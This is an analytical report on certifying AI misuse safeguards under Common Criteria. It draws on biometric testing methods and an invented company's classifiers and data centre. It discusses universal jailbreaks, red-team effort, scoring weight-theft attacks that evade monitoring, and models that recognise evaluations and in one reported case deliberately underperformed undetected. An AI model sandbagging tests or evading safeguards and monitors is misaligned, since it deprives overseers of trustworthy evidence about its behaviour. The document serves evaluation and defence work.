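Common Criteria expects a security target to describe the target of evaluation as the developer delivers it to the customer, but Larkfield delivers only the model's answers. Ordinary cloud software poses the same difficulty. According to Applus+ Laboratories' *Common Criteria Certification for Cloud Services* (2025), evaluators used to skip such software or examine a version that customers could install on their own machines. Separate schemes, such as Germany's C5 and France's SecNumCloud, covered the infrastructure underneath. An installable copy of Larkfield's model would not represent the service well, because it would lack the live monitoring and account controls on which many of the safeguards depend.

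The American scheme tried a direct evaluation with Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that companies use to manage employees' phones. NIAP (2024) issued the certificate on 31 December 2024, which shows that a cloud service can pass. According to NIAP's validation report, the certificate covers release 2411 of the service and one version of the accompanying Android app.

The evaluation used a mobile device management profile that others had already written. The profile mentioned cloud environments but contained no requirements or tests written for them, which complicated exact conformance. Although the service was fairly conventional, the profile left some questions open, and the laboratory, an Applus+ company, sent NIAP a series of technical queries. NIAP settled some with formal decisions, accepted alternative tests or kinds of evidence for certain requirements, and left some issues for later.

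In February 2025 NIAP set general rules for cloud evaluations in Policy Letter 32. According to Applus+ Laboratories, the cloud environment must be authorised under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. If the service relies on its platform for a security function, the platform must be on NIAP's list of evaluated products. The developer must also list every third-party component by name, version and build number. Evaluators therefore take less on trust, because some assumptions about the environment now need evidence from elsewhere.

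Larkfield could borrow this arrangement for its rented data centre, but general approval of a cloud provider would not show that the provider could stop a skilled thief targeting a particular file. The platform rule might be harder to meet. Applus+ warns that few operating systems are on the list and that an evaluated version may be out of date by the time it is listed. Larkfield's cluster also depends on specialised software for AI chips, which would presumably need its own evaluation if it performed a security function.

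A technical community published further guidance in February 2024 and updated it a year later. The community does not meet the criteria for the international groups that write profiles, according to Common Criteria's *CC in the Cloud*, though the standard's development board supports its work. Vendors are still adapting individual profiles. ICCC's 2025 programme included a talk by Oracle on preparing the database profile for the cloud, and its 2026 programme included one by a consultant on compliance strategies for systems with language models.

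Applus+ also lists questions that Policy Letter 32 leaves open for laboratories, including what extra access and evidence they need when they test remotely in an environment that the vendor controls. This matters for Larkfield because it could run the evaluators' accounts on a separate deployment with stricter filters, either deliberately or because it keeps one for testing. A laboratory testing a router knows which device it has, but here the evaluators would need evidence that their requests reach the same model, behind the same safeguards, as everyone else's.

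## How biometric systems are certified

Common Criteria laboratories already evaluate biometric systems, which recognise patterns statistically and sometimes make mistakes. These systems compare a fingerprint, face, eye or vein pattern with a stored record and decide whether both come from the same person. Nobody can list in advance every image of a finger that a phone should accept, just as nobody can list every request that a chatbot should refuse. Biometric profiles therefore include error rates in their requirements, and evaluators make the fakes listed in an agreed catalogue to test the system.

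### Two kinds of error

When a user enrols, the system extracts features from samples of a trait such as a fingerprint and stores them as a template. At each later attempt, it scores a new sample's similarity to the template and accepts the user if the score exceeds a threshold.

The false match rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system wrongly matches when impostors present their own finger or face. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine attempts that it wrongly rejects. The false accept rate and the false reject rate measure the same two errors over whole transactions, each of which may include several attempts.

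Lowering one kind of error usually raises the other. The *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile* (2021), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), warns that impressive error rates can therefore mislead. A developer can bring the false match rate close to zero by raising the threshold, but the device will then reject more rightful users.

### Measuring attacks with fakes

In a presentation attack, someone presents a fake, such as a glue fingerprint, a photograph or a mask, to the sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test the detection of these attacks and report the results. Busch (2024), in *ISO/IEC 30107*, gives the standard's two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of fakes that the detector classifies as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine presentations that it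 classifies as fakes.

Testers calculate the first rate separately for each "species", a class of fakes made by the same method. Otherwise, a detector that caught 990 photographs but missed all ten masks would have an error rate of only 1%.

A fake that gets past the detector must still match the victim's template, so the impostor attack presentation accept rate measures the whole system. It is the share of fakes of one species that the system accepts as the enrolled user. The standard also has a version of this rate for a given attack potential, according to the extract on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech site for product standards.

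### From German fingerprint profiles to an international module

Germany produced two early profiles for devices that detect fake fingers. One, BSI's *Fingerprint Spoof Detection Protection Profile* (2009), is based on policies that the product must enforce, whereas most profiles are based on threats. It requires only functional testing, while the other adds an entry level of vulnerability assessment, according to the German testing company TÜV Informationstechnik (2010). Having two profiles presumably let developers certify a detector that worked on known fakes before anyone could show that it would resist an inventive attacker. BSI later extended its scheme from scanners for one or two fingers to scanners for all ten (ID Tech Wire, *DERMALOG Gets Certified for Germany's Expanded PAD Standard*).

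The 2021 German profile puts verification and attack detection in separate packages. A buyer has to check which of them a certificate covers.

ISO/IEC (2020) adapted Common Criteria to biometrics more generally in the 19989 series. Part 1 adds biometric requirements to the Common Criteria catalogue and extra tasks for evaluators, Part 2 covers recognition errors, and Part 3 covers presentation attacks. All three parts are under revision. Part 1 reached the committee draft stage in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and work on Part 3 began on 20 March 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19989-3*.

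The current international profile for phones is a module that developers add to a general profile for mobile devices. The Biometrics Security international Technical Community (BIO-iTC), a group of certification bodies, laboratories, vendors and academics, wrote the module. It published version 2.0 in February 2025 and a draft of the next version, BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), in January 2026.

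The module covers only unlocking a device. Payments and online banking would need another profile with a higher level of assurance. The only threat every developer must address is a casual attacker who tries their own finger or face. Detecting fakes is optional, so a phone can pass without an evaluator testing it with a photograph.

### An error rate as a requirement

The module's main requirement is that the product verify users with a false match or false accept rate "not exceeding" a value that the developer fills in, which may be at most 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The corresponding limit for false non-matches or false rejects is 5%. The developer also chooses a confidence level of at least 80%, and the upper end of the statistical estimate, not just the measured rate, must stay within the limit.

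BIO-iTC's 2022 guidance for evaluators includes a worked example in which a phone allows five attempts with a thumb or index finger, and its developer claims a false accept rate of at most 0.01% with 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false accepts in *N* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*pN*). This falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3, so a developer who sees no false accepts can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*N*. This is known as the rule of three. For a limit of 0.01%, the developer needs 30,000 trials with no false accepts.

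The developer can test with far fewer than 30,000 people by comparing each person's samples with everyone else's templates. With 174 people, this gives 174 × 173 = 30,102 impostor transactions. Each person also supplies one genuine transaction. Five of these 174 genuine transactions may fail, which puts the upper bound on the false reject rate at 4.5% with 80% confidence.

The comparisons are not independent, since each person takes part in 346 of them. The guidance accepts this loss of statistical precision, but it does not let developers count both directions if the algorithm treats them identically. The same claim would then take 246 people. Stricter claims require many more people. A rule of thumb cited in the module suggests a false accept rate of one in a million for high assurance, which would take 1,733 people and no errors, even with both directions counted.

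The laboratory does not repeat this test, so the 0.01% on a certificate is the developer's own measurement. Evaluators rely entirely on the developer's report, checking that the method was sound and that the developer did not discard unfavorable samples without a documented reason. The guidance justifies this reliance by citing the modest use case and the limit on failed attempts. The developer may recruit its own employees as test subjects, although it should report their age, gender and ethnicity and preferably match them to the expected users.

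### Making and presenting the fakes

Evaluators test presentation attacks themselves, usually without knowing how the detector works. Two laboratories could easily choose different fakes and reach different verdicts on the same phone. To prevent this, BIO-iTC maintains a "toolbox" of recipes for each type of biometric, which list the materials, the production steps and how to present each fake. Evaluators must test every recipe in the relevant toolbox.

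Under the October 2024 instructions from BIO-iTC, the evaluator enrols three people, makes three fakes from each person and presents every fake ten times. The basic level allows an accept rate of up to 15%, and the evaluator applies it to each fake as follows:

| Presentations | Times the phone accepts the fake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 or 1 | Pass |
| 10 | 2 | Present it ten more times |
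| 20 | 2 | Pass |
| Up to 20 | 3 or more | Fail |

The phone has to pass the test with all nine fakes. If it accepted each fake 15% of the time, it would have about a 1% chance of passing, assuming independent presentations. The test is less likely to fail a phone when only one fake works well. A phone that accepts one fake 30% of the time would still pass with that fake in about 16% of tests.

Penetration testing follows and gives the evaluator more freedom. For up to a week, the evaluator can focus on the most successful fakes, improve the recipe, switch test subjects or practise holding the fake at a better angle. The phone fails if any fake reliably exceeds the limit.

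Evaluators rate attack potential with a points table adapted to biometrics. The version in the 2022 guidance scores developing an attack separately from repeating it on a victim, and includes the difficulty of obtaining the victim's biometric data. Spending an afternoon printing a photograph found online to unlock a phone scores 4 points, all because phones limit failed attempts. A mask based on a detailed 3D scan of a cooperating victim might score 17 if it took a week to develop and needed some skill and specialised equipment. At the lowest level of vulnerability analysis, a phone only has to resist attacks scoring below 10 points, so it could pass even if the mask worked every time.

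The 2026 draft has two higher levels of attack detection, for attackers who prepare more thoroughly or study a particular victim. Both lower the permitted accept rate to 7%. Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking* describes a warning from the testing laboratory BixeLab that people often compare such results without regard to the test conditions.

BIO-iTC also has to update the toolbox as new species of fake appear. Evaluators must search for any published since the last edition, but the 2022 guidance lets them use a new one only after BIO-iTC has approved it and issued an update, typically within two weeks. The later instructions generally fix the edition at the start of an evaluation, so that vendors know which attacks will be used to test their product. An attack discovered after that may not be used until the next product is evaluated.

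### Synthetic faces and injected video

An attacker can now generate a moving face from photographs of the victim and play it on a screen in front of the camera. This is still a presentation attack, so existing tests can include it as another species. In August 2023, the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for sign-in standards that runs its own biometric certification, added deepfake video to the two lower levels of attack in its test programme, according to its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024).

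In an injection attack, the attacker feeds prepared video directly into the software in place of the camera's signal. Nothing appears in front of the camera, so a detector that looks for the edge of a screen or the texture of paper finds neither. BSI Group's *Information technology biometric presentation attack detection framework*, the British edition of the first part of ISO/IEC 30107, explicitly limits its scope to attacks at the capture device. The higher levels in the BIO-iTC draft test better fakes, but they don't test injection either.

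The BIO-iTC module requires a phone's biometric sensor to send its data to a protected environment over a path isolated from the main operating system. The rule is about keeping biometric data secret, but the isolation should also make it harder to insert a false signal. Remote identity checks are more exposed to false signals because the person being checked controls the camera, the phone and the software on it.

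Standards for injection attacks are at an earlier stage. BSI Group's *Biometric data injection attack detection* offers definitions, countermeasures and guidance on writing a test plan. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/JWG 7, a joint working group on biometric security, circulated a first working draft, *1st WD ISO/IEC 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection*, in April 2025. By then, FIDO had tested deepfakes on screens for more than a year. Adding deepfakes to an existing catalogue of attacks was easier than writing tests for injection attacks, which the catalogue had left out.

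### Using the method for AI safeguards

Biometric certification shows that Common Criteria can be applied to a component that sometimes fails. A developer of an AI safeguard could likewise claim a maximum error rate, state the confidence level and define what counts as an attempt. The claim would also need to limit how many legitimate requests the safeguard blocks, since a classifier that refused everything would otherwise pass. Evaluators could also test a shared catalogue of attack types, report the results for each type separately, and then spend a fixed amount of time improving the attacks that came closest to working.

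The numbers would be harder to interpret, though. A tester knows whether two fingerprints come from the same finger, but competent graders may disagree about whether an answer gives meaningful help with a weapon. A language model also handles many more tasks than a fingerprint reader, so a low error rate on chemistry questions is little evidence of how it handles requests to write malicious code.

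A catalogue of attacks on AI systems would also go out of date faster than one for biometrics, because anyone can write a new kind of misleading request in minutes and combine it with older ones. Making a new kind of fake finger takes materials and practice, and BIO-iTC can describe the known kinds in a manageable set of recipes. In both fields, a developer can train its product on the attacks in a published catalogue without making it much better at resisting others.

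The largest difference between biometric systems and AI services may be the number of attempts an attacker can make. A fake finger that works 15% of the time has a 56% chance of opening a phone within five independent tries, but after that the phone requires a PIN. At a border gate, a guard may notice someone wearing a mask. An AI service can suspend suspicious accounts, but an attacker can open new ones and automate the requests. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, an attacker who made 30,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

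## Writing AI safeguards as testable requirements

A developer that wants a laboratory to evaluate a safeguard has to state what the safeguard must do in a sentence that evaluators can show to be true or false. Common Criteria has a fixed structure for these sentences, which suits the ordinary code around a learned classifier much better than the classifier itself.

### The grammar of a requirement

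Most functional requirements start as catalogue sentences with blanks. For example, one Common Criteria sentence requires the product to detect when a certain number of failed logins occur. The number is an assignment, a blank that the author fills with a value of the stated type, here a positive integer. Another sentence has a blank for what the product does next. A profile's author can turn that blank into a selection, a closed list of actions from which the developer picks, such as locking the user out or notifying the administrator. A finished security target must not contain any open blanks.

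Authors can also repeat a requirement with different values (iteration) or add detail to it (refinement). A refinement must normally make the requirement stricter, for example by specifying that users authenticate with a password. The contents list of the 2026 ISO/IEC edition still includes all four operations.

If the catalogue has no suitable requirement, the author may define an extended component, a new requirement in the same style. ISO/IEC is considering a class of these for AI. Under the evaluation method from Common Criteria (2022), evaluators check that each extended component is measurable and objective, so that someone can demonstrate whether a product conforms. According to the method, there is no formal way to prove this, and evaluators should use the existing catalogue as their model. They also check that existing components could not clearly express the same requirement.

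Once the developer has filled in the blanks, the evaluator usually has a list to work through, such as the router's cipher suites. Patel points out that evaluators switch each policy on and off individually, and that the profile does not require them to test combinations.

### Why nobody can list learned behaviour

The number of possible inputs is only part of the difficulty of testing a model. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text it reads) has 10^500 possible inputs of 100 tokens. There are endlessly many wrong passwords too, but an evaluator who tries a handful can be confident that the rest will also be rejected, because the code compares what the user typed with a stored value and treats every mismatch alike. An evaluator with access to the source code can confirm this by reading it, so one test can represent a whole group of inputs.

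A classifier learns from examples how to score text, and no line of code shows which requests it will treat alike. Two requests that mean the same thing to a person can get very different scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI developer Anthropic, describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how testers got past the company's classifiers by disguising requests and answers. A test of one wording is therefore weak evidence about another, so an evaluator cannot divide the inputs into groups and test one from each.

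The function also changes with the weights. A developer who patches a router can usually say which entries on the list the patch affects, but retraining a classifier can alter its response to any input, including those the developer meant to leave alone. Safeguards also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5 model is dated 9 June, and according to a changelog entry from two days later, an earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. Some classifiers also depend on the main model's weights. The latest system from Cunningham and colleagues includes a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. A new version of the main model would presumably need a new probe, even if the developer had no other reason to change the safeguard.

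Finally, people discover a classifier's failures by testing it. A profile can require a device to reject a revoked certificate because the fault of accepting one was already known when the profile was written. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had done well in tests before further testing revealed two new classes of attack, which nobody could have included in a profile beforehand.

### Three draft requirements

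Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the rented data centre, has a classifier that blocks help with weapons. It could write its claim in at least three ways:

- An absolute requirement: the classifier shall block every output that gives meaningful help with building a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.
- A statistical requirement: on exchanges drawn at random from [assignment: test population], the classifier shall miss at most [assignment: rate] of the harmful ones and block at most [assignment: rate] of the harmless ones, with [assignment: level] confidence.
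- An architectural requirement: the service shall pass every output through the classifier before a user receives it, withhold the output if the classifier returns no verdict, and log each such failure.

Absolute wording is normal in the catalogue, which, for example, requires the product to authenticate each user before allowing anything else. But an evaluator could never confirm this claim, because one untested request might still refute it. A pass would mean only that the evaluator found no counterexample in the time available. The claim is also very likely false. Cunningham and colleagues, who build such classifiers, write that no defence is perfectly robust. Larkfield could restrict the claim to 500 listed requests, which an evaluator could test in full, but Larkfield could then train the classifier on those same requests.

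The statistical requirement is testable. Suppose Larkfield claims a miss rate of at most 0.1%, and the evaluator draws 3,000 harmful exchanges at random from the agreed population. If the classifier blocks them all, the rule of three, which biometric testers use, gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A single miss would raise that bound to about 0.16%. Even if graders record no misses, the bound rises to 0.11% if they overlook one miss in ten.

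This bound does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses. If *D(x)* is the probability of drawing exchange *x* and *m(x)* is the probability that the classifier misses it, the trials limit the average, Σ *D(x)m(x)*. An attacker looks for an *x* with a high *m(x)*, however rare it is in the test population. If one odd phrasing always gets through and makes up one in a million of the harmful exchanges, the chance that 3,000 draws include it is 0.3%. Larkfield's claim can still be true, but an attacker who knows the phrasing will succeed every time. Drawing the test set from past attacks would make it more relevant, but the next attacker can still choose an input that is not in it.

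The limit on blocking harmless exchanges is easier to test, because people with ordinary questions are not searching for wordings that the classifier will wrongly block, so a random sample of real traffic represents them well. Cunningham and colleagues ran their latest system in the background on live traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. The 0.05% includes any exchanges that the system was right to flag, and it is an average over all subjects. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and accepted that they would sometimes block benign requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology queries diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Larkfield could use iteration to set a separate limit for biology, so that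 a low overall rate does not hide a high one for biologists.

An evaluator could test the architectural requirement much as they would test a router. They would take a request that the classifier reliably blocks and try it on every route by which output leaves the model, then crash the classifier and check that the output stops and the log has an entry. Much of the requirement needs no new wording, because the ISO/IEC catalogue already has a class for audit logs and its information flow control families might cover the routing.

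Larkfield would still have to draft the requirement carefully. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a two-stage system in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a more accurate one. "Every output passes the classifier" would be true only of the first stage. These classifiers also check an answer in batches while the model is still writing it, so Larkfield would have to state how much text may reach the user before a check. The log can record a crash but not a miss, because a system that recognised the miss would have blocked the answer.

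A classifier that approved everything would meet the architectural requirement, which is an obvious weakness. The standard partly addresses this by requiring the developer to show that the requirements together achieve the security objective. Routing every answer through a useless classifier would not achieve the objective of preventing help with weapons. Evaluators check that the objectives remove each threat or "sufficiently" diminish it, but nobody has settled what would be sufficient for weapons. Larkfield's most defensible security target would probably combine the architectural requirement with a statistical limit on wrongly blocked requests and some measure of how hard the classifier is to evade.

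### What developers measure now

Developers mostly measure that difficulty by paying people to attack the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's first system, describes a public bounty programme in which participants looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Their ten test questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

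Cunningham and colleagues tested attacks with eight questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. They called an attack that succeeded on more than five questions a "high-risk vulnerability".

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
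|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |

The figures in the last column depend on how the attackers spend their queries, so they are not reliable failure rates. An attacker who sends a thousand slight variations of a failed idea lowers the figure without making the system any safer. The counts are also small. If the systems in the first two rows were equally vulnerable per query, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one about a quarter of the time. The newer classifier sees the question and the answer together, which makes an improvement plausible, but these counts do not establish one.

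A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage system that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Attackers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the paper's final system without finding one. That is good evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but a reader who knew only the bounty results would have drawn the same conclusion about the two-stage system.

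OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model without the classifiers that protect it in production. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that other models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share that Astra refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that had not contributed to Astra's training data, which is a sensible check on whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks. The intervals account for chance variation within this kind of prompt, but not for new kinds of attack.

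In a second test, automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and OpenAI counts a success only if Astra avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. This measure is closer to what a buyer needs to know about a safeguard, because a single failure counts against the model. Larkfield could put such a claim in a security target by naming the attacker and the value of *n*, though the claim would cover only that attacker.

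### Safety cases for safeguards

Other researchers start from the harm and ask whether the safeguards keep it low enough. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to help with severe harm, or that control measures keep the risk from a capable model low.

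Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the argument from control measures for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get them answered. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. It then combines these curves with estimates of how patient real attackers are. If attackers make *a* attempts a year, each success does damage *D*, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend, the expected annual harm is

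*R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*.

The assistant's contribution is the difference between *R* with the assistant and *R* without it. Safeguards reduce this difference by delaying success. Suppose an attacker could get 30 useful answers from an unprotected model in 10 days, and evading the safeguards adds 20 days. The attacker then has to work until day 30 for the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 10, and an attacker who gives up after three weeks never reaches it.

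The safety case can thus accept that a safeguard sometimes fails, provided that making it fail takes the attacker enough effort. The case also covers the period after release, when the developer keeps attacking its own safeguards and has a month to fix them or restrict access if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. In one simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. A month would be too slow for harms that need only a few answers, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

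Common Criteria evaluators take the list of threats and the assumptions about the environment as given. In the safety case, the developer must support much of this with evidence, for example by showing that the testers are at least as competent as the attackers and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. This is an advantage for AI safeguards, but much of the evidence is expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their harm estimate a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A laboratory could check the red team's records or compare the tested safeguards with the deployed ones, but it could hardly give a pass or fail verdict on how patient attackers are.

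### When the model recognises the test

The safety case also includes a claim that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will in deployment. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this claim partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. They also thought a model was unlikely to have goals of its own that involved helping novices cause large-scale harm. The argument about goals still seems fair for misuse, but the argument about faking good behaviour has become harder to rely on.

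Common Criteria assumes that a product will behave for customers as it did in the laboratory. For a router, evaluators identify the version and configuration they tested, and a customer's router with the same firmware and settings should treat a forged certificate the same way. An AI model can behave differently in deployment than it did in testing, even with identical weights, because any signs that a test is under way are part of its input.

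Recent models often detect those signs. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was in an evaluation, and that its internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. Forkast, a news site, reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

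Models that notice they are being tested do not necessarily behave differently, and Anthropic had seen only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. But it is hard to know how far to trust such findings. OpenAI checks whether Astra reasons about grading or monitoring by reading its written chain of thought, which misses any reasoning the model does not write down. Astra also has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform in evaluations without getting caught, it succeeded. This shows only that Astra can do so when instructed, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI still cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic has also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to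 "low" after incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

A model that recognises a test of its misuse safeguards might refuse more carefully than it would in ordinary use, leading the evaluator to overrate those safeguards. It might also answer a dangerous request because it infers that no real person is asking, leading the evaluator to underrate them.

Larkfield's architectural requirement would still hold if the model recognised a test, because the code sends every answer to the classifier either way. A separate classifier is probably less affected than the model, since it only scores text. The statistical bound is more vulnerable if Larkfield claims it for the model's own refusals. If the model recognised 41.1% of the 3,000 clean trials as tests, and those trials provide no evidence about real use, 1,767 remain and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. The 41.1%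 is Apollo's figure, which may not apply to tests of misuse. If the model recognised all the trials without saying so, the evaluator has no bound for real use.

Evaluators could make their tests harder to recognise, for instance by sending requests from ordinary customer accounts during ordinary work. They could also ask for access to the model's internal representations. If these distinguish tests from real use as reliably as Anthropic suggests, an evaluator could report how many of the 3,000 trials the model had recognised as tests. To do this, the laboratory would need to inspect the model while it runs, probably with the developer's own tools.

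## Rating the effort needed to attack an AI system

To test how well a product resists someone who searches for its weak points, Common Criteria evaluators attack it themselves and score the effort each successful attack takes. This score, called the attack potential, determines whether the product passes. Testing an AI safeguard on a random sample of requests cannot show how well it resists such an attacker.

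### Five levels of vulnerability analysis

The requirements for this work form a family labelled AVA_VAN. Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators write a penetration test for each candidate flaw they find, in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it. They then run the tests and rate the attacks that work.

At higher levels, evaluators search more evidence and the product has to withstand a stronger attacker:

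| Level | Where evaluators look for flaws | Attacker to withstand | Product fails if an attack works at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public sources and user guidance | Basic | 9 points or fewer |
| 2 | Also design documents and a list of third-party components | Basic | 9 points or fewer |
| 3 | Also research papers, with a closer look at parts that raised concern | Enhanced-Basic | 13 points or fewer |
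| 4 | All design evidence, following a plan made in advance | Moderate | 19 points or fewer |
| 5 | As level 4 | High | 24 points or fewer |

A product can pass with a known flaw if exploiting it takes more effort than the claimed level covers. Evaluators record such a flaw as a residual vulnerability, but they may not look very hard for one. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), the procedure tends to disregard attacks that are clearly two or more categories above the claimed level.

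### The points table

Evaluators score five factors and add up the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
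| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the techniques for devising new attacks. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams at the developer, and only a few individuals have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity depends on how much time with the product and how many samples of it the attacker needs. A "moderate" window means less than a month of access and fewer than a hundred samples. If the attack requires more access than anyone could get, evaluators treat it as impossible.

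The methodology gives the example of a terminal that accepts pass numbers of at least four digits and limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. There are 5,026 permitted four-digit numbers, so an attacker needs about 2,513 guesses on average, which takes 42 hours. A layman with ordinary equipment can do this. The attack scores a single point, for elapsed time, and the terminal would fail at every level.

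Common Criteria warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Attack potential is also supposed to depend on motivation, but the table has no row for it.

### Attacks on learned models

Besides jailbreaks, the attacks that matter most for AI models are evasion (altering an input, as with the patch on the stop sign), data poisoning and model extraction. Some of these fit the table poorly. For example, a poisoner acts before the product exists, so it is unclear what "window of opportunity" would mean. Poisoning may also deserve fewer points than evaluators would expect, since the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2025 that it may be easier than previously believed.

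### Scoring a jailbreak

Suppose two people who know language models well attack Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples. They work for 60 hours spread over three weeks, write a program to automate their requests, and use 15 accounts because Larkfield keeps suspending them. They end up with a universal jailbreak for questions about weapons. Two evaluators could score the same facts like this:

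| Factor | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 60 hours is under a week: 1 | Three weeks on the calendar: 4 |
| Expertise | They know the type of product: 3 | They devised a new attack: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Anyone can open an account: 0 | 15 accounts count as 15 samples: 4 |
| Equipment | A laptop and a simple script: 0 | An extensive attack program: 4 |
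| Total | 4 | 18 |

Larkfield's safeguards fail at every level with 4 points but pass level 3 with 18. If the pair also needed a chemist to check the answers, an evaluator might award 8 points for multiple experts, bringing the total to 20, and the safeguards would pass level 4.

Both evaluators have read the definitions correctly, but they disagree because the table was not written for a service where samples are accounts and the attacker works in the evenings. A version of the table for AI could settle these questions by rule, for example by counting hours of work rather than calendar time. It would also need a rule for reliability, because the current table has no row for whether a jailbreak works on half of requests or nearly all of them.

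### Scoring a theft of the weights

Now suppose a criminal group takes over the account of one of Larkfield's thirty administrators. It prepares for three weeks. Larkfield's monitoring would detect a fast copy, so the group spends two months copying the two terabytes, at about 33 gigabytes a day.

The whole attack takes almost three months, which scores 10 points. Breaking in takes an expert, which adds 6. The group needs to know the layout of the cluster, which Larkfield keeps within one team, and this adds 7. It needs access for more than a month, which counts as difficult and adds 10. The group needs only ordinary computers, which add 0. The total is 33, well above the 24 points that level 5 covers.

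If the monitoring does not work, the group can copy everything in an afternoon. The time score falls to 4 and the opportunity score to 1, so the total is 4 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 18, and the cluster fails level 4. It is useful that the score depends on the monitoring, because an evaluator can test the monitoring before settling the score.

The result for a dishonest administrator is harder to justify. An administrator who can silence the alarms might take the file within a few days (1), with a proficient person's skills (3), sensitive knowledge (7) and easy access (1). The total is 12 points, enough for the cluster to pass level 2. But 7 of those points are for knowledge the administrator already has, because the table rates how closely the developer guards information, regardless of who the attacker is. Without them the total is 5, and the cluster fails at every level. If the security target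 assumes that administrators are honest, nobody scores this attack.

### Effort measured so far

Researchers have measured how long jailbreaks take to find, which gives a comparison for these invented scores. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but finding one is taking longer for some models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies also said that on one model, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

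On the Common Criteria table, an attack that takes 10 minutes and one that takes 7 hours both score zero for elapsed time. A developer could therefore make its safeguards take about forty times longer to break without raising that score.

At the other extreme, people found only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in more than 3,700 hours of red-teaming, according to AISI. One person working full time would need almost two years to work that many hours, which scores 19 for elapsed time, while a hundred people could do it in a week, which scores 1. The expertise score does not offset this difference, because several proficient people still count as proficient. Attackers also spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's later classifiers without success. If every hour had the same chance of success, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that one success takes at least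 570 hours on average. Real searches are less regular, since one new idea can open up many attacks.

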